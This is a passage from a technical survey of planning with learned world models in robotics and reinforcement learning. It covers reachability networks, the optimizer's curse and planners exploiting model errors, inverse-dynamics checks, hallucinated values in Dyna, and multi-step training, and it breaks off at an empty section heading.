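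*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that with a *sound* abstraction, which meets a strict logical condition, a planner can fill in the steps of an abstract plan in order and never has to go back and change an earlier step. If a plan has 20 steps and there are three ways to carry out each, the planner has to check at most 60 possibilities. Without this guarantee, it may have to search all 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

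Even hand-written planning problems can rarely guarantee downward refinement, according to *The Fast Downward Planning System*. Bacchus and Yang therefore also analysed the case in which an abstract plan can be filled in only with some probability p. If p is 0.36 and the plans are independent, a planner has to try about three of them on average. This takes little time inside a computer, but a robot that discovers the problem only by acting may drop something or get stuck on the first try. Alternative plans also aren't independent if they share the same faulty step.

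A planned sequence of skills can be followed if every state in which one skill can end is also a state in which the next can start. Designers can sometimes build skills that meet this condition, but it is much harder to check for learned skills, because both sets of states are known only from examples. A new object or a worn wheel can also change the states in which one skill ends without changing those in which the next can start.

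Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, use failed plans to repair the abstraction. Their robot has ready-made skills such as picking up a block, and it learns a description of each skill: the *preconditions* that must hold before it can start and the *effects* it will have. A symbolic planner strings these together, and the robot carries out the result. They distinguish two types of failure:

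- A plan is *infeasible* if one of its skills fails to execute, for example because the robot tries to pick up a coffee jug whose handle faces the wrong way.
- A plan is *not satisficing* if every skill executes but the goal is not achieved.

Checking whether every skill ran helps locate the fault in a failed plan. If they all ran and the planner had predicted that they would reach the goal, at least one predicted effect must be wrong. If a skill could not run, either its preconditions are incomplete or an earlier skill didn't have its predicted effect.

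To find a missing precondition, Liang and colleagues show a vision-language model pictures of states in which the skill worked and states in which it failed. They prompt the model to write short programs that distinguish the two kinds of state, such as a test of whether the jug is inside the coffee machine. The system then keeps the small set of programs that best predicts whether the skill will succeed.

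The method solved nearly all test tasks in five simulated environments, even though the tasks involved more objects than it had practised on. One environment included marble blocks too heavy for the robot to lift. The correct answer to some tasks there was that no plan exists, so a planner that always returned its best attempt would have failed them.

Preconditions can also be too strict. A version of the system with a simpler way of learning them sometimes wrongly required the jug to be in the machine before the robot could pour from it. That error rules out plans that would work, and the robot may never discover it because it doesn't try plans that have been ruled out. The experiments also relied on skills programmed by people and on information about whether each skill had succeeded.

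### Shortcuts in latent space

A planner of the LeWorldModel type can choose an impossible route even though it uses no graph or list of skills. It ranks plans only by latent distance to the goal, so if the encoder places the two sides of a wall close together, a plan that stops at the wall scores almost as well as one that reaches a goal just beyond it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, call this a latent shortcut. Their remedy, RC-aux, gives LeWorldModel a small additional network that predicts reachability.

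The network outputs R(z, z′, h), the estimated probability that the robot can get from latent state z to latent state z′ within h steps. Unlike a distance, this probability depends on the direction of travel and the number of steps available. The network is trained on four kinds of examples.

1. If a recording reaches z′ within h steps of z, the pair is labelled reachable.
2. If the same recording reaches z′ only after more than h steps, the pair is labelled unreachable for that h.
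3. Two states from different recordings are also labelled unreachable.
4. Some examples start from a state that the model predicted, because the planner will ask about predicted states.

Pairs of states that a recording connects in more than h steps are important because, without them, the network could ignore h and learn only whether two states come from the same recording. For example, if a recording takes 12 steps from z to z′, the correct label is 0 for h = 8 and 1 for h = 15.

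These labels all reflect what the recordings contain, not what the robot can do. If a recorded robot wandered for 20 steps between two points that are three steps apart, the label for ten steps is wrong. A state from another recording may even show the robot in an adjacent spot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network learns which states the data shows to be reachable, so more varied recordings with more direct routes should make it more accurate.

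The planner can then lower the cost of plans that pass through a state from which the goal is reachable in the remaining time. For a plan with H steps, the new cost is

C × max(m, 1 − λ · R*)

where C is the old cost, R* is the highest reachability estimate at any point along the plan, λ sets the strength of the discount and m is a small minimum. On the Wall task λ is 0.85, so a plan with R* = 1 keeps only 15% of its cost.

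In the two rooms, suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead and compares two sampled plans. The first drives up to the wall and stops 1.5 metres from the goal, for a cost of 2.25 if latent distance equals distance across the floor. The second reaches the door after five steps, then wanders and ends 2 metres from the goal, for a cost of 4. The old planner prefers the first plan. But the robot could have reached the goal from the door in the five remaining steps, so R* is 1 and the second plan's cost falls to 0.6. The new planner keeps the second plan and can improve its second half in the next round.

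The formula also shows two limits. If the goal is more than H steps away, no plan should earn the discount, so the discount can't make up for a planning horizon that is too short. And if the transition model itself predicts that the robot passes through the wall, the predicted state on the far side is close to the goal, so the plan earns the full discount even though its first half is impossible.

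Besides using a reachability network, RC-aux trains the transition model to predict several steps ahead. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, with 250 episodes per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version of LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training only | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Multi-step prediction | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| Reachability training | 92.4 | 60.0 |
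| Both | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| Both, and reachability in the planner's cost | 98.0 | 83.6 |

On Wall, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Changes to training produced 22 of those 31 percentage points, before the planner used the reachability estimates. Multi-step prediction contributed more to this training gain than reachability training did, which suggests that inaccurate rollouts were at least as large a problem as latent shortcuts. In TwoRoom, nearly all of the training gain came from reachability training.

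RC-aux did not help with pushing the T-shaped block, where success was 90.8% compared with 91.2% for longer training. Its gain in moving a cube was within the normal variation between test groups. DINO-WM, which has a much larger image network, has a reported success rate of 96% on Wall. RC-aux seems to correct a weakness of a small model that matters most when there is an obstacle to go around.

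### Rejecting impossible targets

Some planners use a network to generate plausible states as intermediate targets. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) divides impossible targets into two classes: those that can never occur, such as a picture of a maze with no agent in it, and real states that the agent can't reach from its current state.

In one example, an agent in a game must collect a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. It can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a state without it. An image of such a state still looks normal, so a check for realistic images would not detect that the state is unreachable.

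Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone and train a second network to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each real step from s to s′, the estimate for a target g moves towards

D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g)

with D(s′, g) = 0 if s′ matches the target, and infinity if the episode ends without reaching it. For a target that the agent never reaches, nothing ever sets the estimate to zero, so it goes on rising. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps, which lets the planner ask about any time limit. If a model predicts that a state comes next but the network gives little probability to reaching it in one step, the planner rejects the prediction.

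The evaluator's training data has to include impossible targets. Hindsight relabelling, a common method, treats states that the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals. An evaluator trained only on these targets has no examples of states that don't exist, and it may rate them as easy to reach. Zhao and colleagues add targets produced by the generator and states from other episodes.

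They tested several types of agent in small grid worlds, where they could calculate exactly which targets were reachable. Agents with the evaluator made fewer plans around impossible targets and performed better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that if the evaluator works well, a bad target wastes only the computing time needed to generate and reject it.

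An evaluator of this type checks whether the agent can reach a target, but not whether it can continue from there. Zhao and colleagues prove that a target representing several states is reachable if at least one of those states is. The target "at the door" passes this test even if the robot usually stops too far to one side to drive through.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

Impossible routes can have causes other than a false map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed the start, the destination and turns such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next turn without ever receiving a map. Some learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

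On ordinary tests, the models' top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

The shortest-route model also produced fewer valid routes when it was forced to take detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 50% cut it to zero. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its turns were random. Shortest routes contain few examples of a driver who is off course, so they provide little training on the streets that a detour requires.

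Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found that this conclusion was wrong for that model. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A simple readout also correctly predicted the next intersection for 89% of the legal moves they tested. When they edited the activity to put the taxi at a neighbouring intersection, the model usually output a correct move for the new position, so it does use this internal map.

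The model makes illegal moves mainly because it misrepresents the taxi's location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in the same 1,600 numbers. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test.

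Beckmann and colleagues checked this by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a difficult detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so the model has other weaknesses.

Vafa and colleagues considered whether a good map with occasional errors could explain their result. They added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and obtained a much better reconstruction. But the model's errors cluster in particular situations, so the comparison could not rule out this explanation.

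Their original conclusion still fits the models trained on shortest routes. In one of these, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, and the readout found the next intersection for 24% of moves. A stronger position signal would not be enough for that model, because most of the map is missing.

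## How search selects the model's mistakes

A shortest-path search uses any false link that shortens the route, so a map with very few errors can still give an impossible route. A planner that compares rollouts has the same problem. A plan can get the best predicted score because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called *model exploitation*.

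### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the statistical effect behind this in 2006, in a paper on business decisions, and named it the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be a plan's true value and v̂ its estimate. Let w be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is truly best. The estimate for w is at least as high as the one for b, and the true value of w is at most that of b, so

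v̂(w) − v(w) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b)

The right-hand side is the error for one fixed plan, which averages zero. The left-hand side is how much the chosen plan is overrated. Its average is never negative, and it is positive if errors ever change which plan scores highest.

The effect is largest when all the plans are equally good. In that case, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate depends only on the number of plans and the standard deviation of the errors.

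| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 |

The agent loses nothing in this case, because any other plan would have been just as good, but it gets less than it estimated. When the plans differ in true value, the errors can also lead it to choose a worse one, though larger differences make that less likely. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again measured in standard deviations of the error. As Δ rises from 1 to 3, the agent's chance of picking the best plan rises from 73% to 98%, and the average overestimate falls from 0.54 to 0.07. Their original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 for Δ = 1, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation, so the overestimate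 shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

Shared errors reduce the effect. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks a plan with a high estimate. If both plans always have the same error, the chosen plan's estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. Many of the 9,000 rollouts in a CEM search resemble one another, so the figure of 3.8 is probably too high for them.

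Errors are more dangerous when they are larger for some plans than for others, because search can then lead a robot to the places where its model is least accurate. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans. For the 990 that stay in familiar places, the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. For the ten that pass through places missing from the training data, the standard deviation is 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be one of those ten about 99% of the time.

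Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the value expected before the plan was evaluated, and moves unreliable estimates further. For example, suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and plan B has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. The corrected estimates are 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so the planner should choose A. If all the standard errors were equal, the correction would lower the estimates but leave their order unchanged. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a planner, this would require an estimate of how wrong its model is likely to be about each plan.

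### Longer searches, worse plans

The cross-entropy method draws each new round of samples around the best ones from the round before, rather than choosing from a fixed list. A neural network gives similar predictions for similar action sequences, so plans similar to an overrated one are usually overrated too, and the next round can find one that is even more overrated.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, Tian, Wen and Li measured how often this happens with published world models. They ran DINO-WM on 148 problems from the Wall task, and LeWorldModel on 200 problems each from TwoRoom and Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Both models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and each plan contains five blocks. CEM ran for its usual 30 rounds with 300 sequences each. Its plan after each round was the average of the current bell curve.

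Most tests carry out only the final plan. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round in the simulator, always from the same starting point, and compared each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, calculated from the image the robot reached.

On Wall, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which the planner uses to score plans, kept falling while the true cost rose. The decline was much smaller in the other two tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

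Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall. In round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By round 20 this had dropped to 44%, so most of the difference came from model error. This fits the optimizer's curse. Candidates differ a lot in quality in early rounds but are fairly similar in later ones, so the model's errors matter more as the search goes on.

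A model can rank plans well overall and still lead the planner to choose a bad one. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compares predicted and realized costs by rank correlation, and notes that this measure covers all the candidates, whereas CEM uses only those with low predicted costs.

Tian and colleagues also count the problems that the plan from at least one round would have solved, and define the *adversarial rate* as the share of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. This measure can exaggerate the harm done by a longer search, because a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 30 plans happened to work. On Cube, the rate was 16%, although overall success fell only four percentage points from its peak.

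They calculated the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These included a third model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, *model predictive path integral* control (MPPI), which averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with lower costs. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the rate was at most 8%. It was zero for DINO-WM with CEM in block-pushing and in a simple maze, so a long search doesn't always replace a working plan with one that fails.

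The effect also occurs in models that receive the state directly instead of working from images. Tian and colleagues cite a 2019 example from Boney and colleagues, in which the true return fell over the planning rounds while the predicted return stayed high.

### A fault in the recordings

Much of the planning failure on Wall came from faulty data. The published recordings contain camera images and the robot's position. The robot moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out recordings looked normal because they had the same fault. It underestimated by half how far an action would move the robot, and CEM exploited this error by selecting plans with actions that were too large.

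When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. In a test on 50 problems, the same extra training on the original positions brought success to only 42%, so the improvement came from the correction.

The Wall result therefore clearly shows how thoroughly a search can exploit one systematic error, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens with sound data. Cube is better evidence of the frequency, with adversarial rates of 16% for CEM and 17% for MPPI. LeWorldModel also had a 47% rate on the arm task Reacher. The paper reports no faulty labels for Cube or Reacher, though it traces the cause in detail only for Wall.

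Lowering the average error did not reduce the adversarial rate on TwoRoom. Recalculating some of the network's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Why bad plans are hard to detect

One precaution is to limit every action to the range that appears in the training data. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate to 37%. But it lowered success on the other two tasks, from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been outside the range. The failed plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

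Another precaution is to reject plans whose predicted states look unlike anything in the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this kind of novelty on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They evaluated each score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed plan as more novel than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

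| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores based on predicted states do badly because the planner has already searched for a rollout that ends near the goal, and the goal looks normal. A failed plan's rollout therefore looks realistic, even though the planned actions don't produce it. In 95% of failed plans on Cube, and all but one on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

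### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy checks whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. It uses an *inverse dynamics model*, a network g trained on recordings of real movements to estimate the action that led from one state to the next. Suppose a plan has the robot drive half a metre, but the world model predicts that it will end up a metre away. In the recordings, moving that far took a metre of driving, so g returns one metre. The mismatch reveals a problem with the plan, even though the predicted state looks normal.

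These world models predict only one state per block of five actions, which limits what g can recover. A robot that drives half a metre east and then half a metre north ends up in the same place as one that goes north first. On open floor, the states at the start and end of a block therefore determine the sum of its actions, but not the individual actions or their order. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the sum had an R² of 0.96, while one that estimated the individual actions had an R² of −0.04, no better than always guessing the average. Using more than twenty times as many parameters hardly improved the second result, because the two states don't contain the information needed to recover the individual actions.

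A check on individual actions would therefore penalize good plans. For example, if each block consists of two actions along a line, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same place. If they are equally common, the best estimate g can make is (0.5, 0.5), which differs from either block by a squared error of 0.5. Both plans receive this penalty even if the model predicted their results perfectly. A check on the sum of the two actions gives both plans a penalty of zero.

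Tian and colleagues call their method the *round-trip check*. For each plan, they calculate the average mismatch over its blocks,

r = average of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − (sum of the actions in block t)‖²

and add it to the predicted cost C:

new cost = C + β · (σ_C / σ_r) · r

Here σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of C and r among the plans in the current round. Their ratio puts the two quantities on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check can miss some bad plans and still work, as long as it penalizes the overrated plan enough to cancel its advantage in predicted cost over a good one.

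The table shows all thirteen combinations, with success rates for following the final plan without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate describes its average plan, while the success rates describe the sampled plan it normally carries out.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
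| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, block-pushing | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
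| JEPA-WM, block-pushing | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, block-pushing | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, maze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check brought CEM on Wall close to the 82% it achieved with corrected data, without retraining the world model. The extra network trained in 15 minutes or less, and planning took 0.2% to 3.1% longer. Stopping CEM at its best round gave only 56% on Wall, and penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of models gave 61%.

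But success fell in five of the six combinations with a low adversarial rate, by as much as 15 percentage points. Tian and colleagues recommend not using the check on such planners, and suggest measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems before deciding whether to use it. The gain on Reacher was also small. The arm moves by joint torques, whose effect depends on more than their sum.

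Replanning removes much of the check's benefit. On Wall, success with replanning was 88% without the check and 89% with it. The difference is small partly because the standard test stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

Even with the check, a longer search can reduce success. On Wall, success fell from 76% with 30 rounds to 65% with 60, probably because the inverse model also makes mistakes and a long enough search can find plans that exploit both networks' errors at once.

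### Other uses of inverse models

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), a July 2026 preprint, introduced the idea of adding an inverse-dynamics penalty to the planning cost. The penalty applies when the action inferred from a predicted transition differs from the planned one. *ACID* also introduced the scaling by standard deviations that the round-trip check uses. The paper reports better planning across four world models and six tasks.

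The gains vary widely, according to Sina's *POSTECH与KAIST联手解决AI规划中的幻觉问题* (2026), a Chinese news summary of this work by two South Korean universities. With LeWorldModel, success rose by 4% on Cube and in block-pushing and by 12% on Reacher. The largest improvements came from DINO-WM on soft materials. The average distance from the target shape fell from 1.38 to 0.56 when a robot arranged a rope and from 0.49 to 0.30 when it pushed loose grains. In a navigation test based on real recordings, the position error fell by only 2.3%.

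ACID compares individual actions, which makes sense if the world model predicts a state after every action. Tian and colleagues tested this version on their own models, which predict one state per block of five actions. Without replanning, it still raised success from 39% to 64% on Wall and from 64% to 71% on Cube, though it helped less than checking the sum. With replanning, it lowered success on Wall from 88% to 76%. They used their own inverse network instead of the original one, so this was not a full test of ACID.

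Inverse models can also help during training. *FICReg* trains one on real transitions, freezes it, and uses it to check the world model's predictions as that model learns. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses the agreement between forward and inverse predictions to find the world model's errors so that the world model can improve. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) trains the inverse model together with the world model and uses it to suggest the first action sequence for the search. During training, a frozen copy of the inverse model checks that the world model's predicted states still contain information about the actions.

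Making actions easy to recover from latent states doesn't guarantee good plans. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* compares two encoders trained with inverse models. With both, actions were about equally easy to recover from the change between consecutive latent states, but one encoder led to less success in block-pushing.

### Values of states that do not exist

Some agents use a world model to learn the value of each action instead of searching for a plan at every step. *Dyna*, a method that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, mixes real experience with simulated transitions. From each transition, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

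r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The agent thus uses one estimate to improve another, which is known as *bootstrapping*.

Learning from simulated transitions can go wrong if the model predicts a next state that doesn't exist. In the two rooms, a robot touching the wall opposite the goal must drive nine steps to reach it. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the best real route is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that driving north puts the robot inside the wall, and the value network happens to give that position a value of 1. The target for driving north is then 0.9, so the robot drives into the wall instead of toward the door. Each real bump lowers the estimate for driving north, but simulated transitions raise it again. The robot can never visit the inside of the wall, so it never gets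 the real experience that would correct the value there.

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a common reason for Dyna's failures is that it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated states, which makes it harder to learn a good policy. The paper calls this the *hallucinated value hypothesis*. One wrong prediction is enough to cause the problem, even in a short rollout.

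In a later version of this work, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis by comparing different kinds of updates. Some used models that predict forwards, and others used *predecessor models*, which start from a real state and predict what might have come before it. With a predecessor model, the agent can update the values of other states only towards those of real ones. A false state then receives a value but doesn't pass it on directly.

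The researchers first used a grid world surrounded by a border that the agent can't enter. The model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border, and every state started with a value of 1. Three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states soon stopped improving, and their agents kept heading for the border. Two methods that used only the values of real states as targets earned much more reward. The result shows that the mechanism can do serious harm, but the researchers had built in both the false states and their high values.

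Aminmansour and colleagues compared the Dyna methods with Q-learning, which uses no model, in three standard tasks. The Dyna models were trained on 100,000 recorded transitions, and their errors arose from that training. In Catcher, a simple game, and Puddleworld, a navigation task, the three vulnerable methods did worse than Q-learning. The multi-step predecessor method, which avoids simulated targets, did best.

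Other results support the hypothesis less clearly. In Cartpole, two of the three vulnerable methods did better than Q-learning. In Puddleworld, a one-step predecessor method that also avoids simulated targets did worse than Q-learning, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. The multi-step method spreads this information quickly, so avoiding hallucinated values may explain only part of its success. When the models continued to learn during the task, the vulnerable methods still generally did worse, but the performance of some predecessor methods also declined.

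Value estimates can be badly wrong even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from fixed recordings and short simulated rollouts. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, existing methods failed completely on most of the tasks.

The cause is the length of the rollouts. Suppose each one starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps. Some states may be five steps from the nearest recorded state, so the agent can reach them only at the end of a rollout. It uses their values as targets but never tries an action there, so it never corrects those values. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. When the agent looks for actions with the highest value, it favours those that lead to overrated edge states, and the error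 spreads to other states.

The value estimates grew so large that they would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, so inflated rewards in the model could not explain the estimates. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem.

Shortening rollouts to limit compounding error can therefore create a different error in the values. Many earlier methods penalized uncertainty about the model's predictions, and Sims and colleagues conclude that this penalty worked mainly by limiting these untrained values. With the true dynamics, there is no uncertainty to penalize, so the protection disappears.

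## Training models to stay accurate over many steps

A one-step model trains only on real states, but after the first step of a rollout its inputs are its own predictions. Shorter rollouts reduce the problem, but they limit how far ahead the planner looks and can cause the errors in value that Sims and colleagues found. Other remedies change the model's training or form so that longer rollouts stay accurate.

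The obvious method is to train on the error of the whole rollout. Venkatraman (2017) explains why this is hard even for a linear model, which multiplies the state by a matrix A at every step. One-step training minimizes Σ‖sₜ₊₁ − Asₜ‖², and a simple formula gives the best A. Training on rollouts from s₀ minimizes Σ‖sₜ − Aᵗs₀‖², which has no such formula and can have several local minima. For example, if the state is a single number that goes from 1 to 0.81 in two steps, multiplying by either 0.9 or −0.9 at each step fits perfectly.

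Venkatraman notes that when a model is so stable that old errors die out, its predictions also settle towards an average and stop changing, as they did in a test on video of a fireplace.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) proposed *Data as Demonstrator* in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. The method keeps one-step training but changes the training data.

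1. Train a one-step model on the recorded pairs (sₜ, sₜ₊₁).
2. Roll the model out from the start of each recording to get the predicted states ŝ₁, ŝ₂, ….
3. Pair each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, (ŝₜ, sₜ₊₁), and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Train again and repeat.

The target comes from the recording because the real system often can't be started from the state the model predicted. For example, a weight on a string of length 1 always lies on a circle, but a model may predict a point off the circle, where nobody can start the real pendulum.

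The method needs no new recordings and works with any one-step learner, including ones without usable gradients. Venkatraman and colleagues also prove that if a learner does about as well on average, over many rounds of training, as the best single model, the bound on its multi-step error grows in proportion to the length of the rollout instead of exponentially. The method significantly improved predictions for both physical systems and video textures. In *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (2016), Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues extended it to systems with actions and used it to control physical robots.

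However, some of the added pairs are false. Suppose a recorded robot moves 10 centimetres per step, and the model's first prediction is 12 centimetres. The recorded robot is at 20 centimetres one step later, so the new pair is 12 → 20. This trains the model to make up for its mistake by predicting a move of only 8 centimetres. But a real robot at 12 centimetres would move to 22. If the data contains equally many 12 → 20 and 12 → 22 pairs, a model trained on squared error learns to predict 21, which is wrong for the real robot and corrects only half of the model's mistake. This conflict doesn't arise for predicted states that can't occur, such as the pendulum off its circle.

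*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) introduced a similar method called *hallucinated replay*, which adds the model's own samples to the training data so that the model predicts sensibly when given them as input. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) later derived an error bound showing that planning performance depends more closely on a model's ability to correct itself than on its one-step error. The resulting algorithm has guarantees for deterministic environments, even if the network can't represent the environment perfectly.

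A planner also needs rewards for the predicted states. A reward model trained only on real states may give an arbitrary reward to a state that can't occur, which can mislead the planner just as a hallucinated value can. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) therefore extends the method with a bound that accounts for the reward model's behaviour in states the transition model generates.

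### Rollout losses

Neural networks make it practical to train on the whole rollout, because an optimizer can calculate how each parameter affects every later prediction. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, use the following loss for a latent model:

loss = average of (1/K) · Σ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖², for k from 1 to K

where ẑ₀ = z₀ and ẑₖ = f(ẑₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)

They set K to 5, so each training example consists of six frames. With K = 1, this is the ordinary one-step loss.

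Data as Demonstrator treats a predicted state as a fixed input, whereas a rollout loss also adjusts the earlier step that produced it. Training with a rollout loss can therefore reduce error by making each step more accurate or by making the model magnify earlier errors less. The extra steps slow training, from 6.5 updates per second to 2.9 for LeWorldModel.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training LeWorldModel this way lowered its average planning success rate over four tasks from 82.7% to 77.8%, with the same training windows and budget. They trained only one model per method and task, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the drop. Li and colleagues, who developed RC-aux, had found that multi-step training of the same model helped a lot on Wall but very little in TwoRoom. A rollout loss by itself therefore doesn't reliably improve planning.

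### Predicting several steps at once

A model that jumps directly from the first state to a later one never has to use its own output as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train H separate functions. The first predicts the state after one action, the second predicts the state after two actions, and so on up to H:

ŝₕ = fₕ(s₀, a₀, …, aₕ₋₁)

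If a policy chooses the actions, it uses each predicted state to pick the next action. But every prediction still starts from the real state, s₀.

They compare limits on the valuation error over H steps without discounting. For the one-step model, the limit is

C · Σ (H − h) · (average one-step error at step h)

and for the multi-step model it is

C · Σ (average error of the h-step prediction)

Both sums run from h = 1 to H − 1, and C measures how quickly the reward changes with the state. With H = 8 and an average error of ε everywhere, the limits are 28Cε and 7Cε. But predictions further ahead are usually harder, and if the error of the h-step prediction is hε, the second limit rises to 28Cε, the same as the first.

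Asadi and colleagues prove that the h-step error grows slowly for a certain class of networks, but their final comparison assumes that the networks fit the training data equally well for every h. That assumption is optimistic near a door frame, where tiny differences in the first state determine where the robot is eight steps later.

The multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model on three standard tasks, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm swings itself up. The agents used rollouts of up to eight steps from the models to estimate values. Training the multi-step model takes H times as much computation as training the one-step model, but rollouts take the same amount, and total running time was always less than double that of the one-step model.

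### One network for any number of steps

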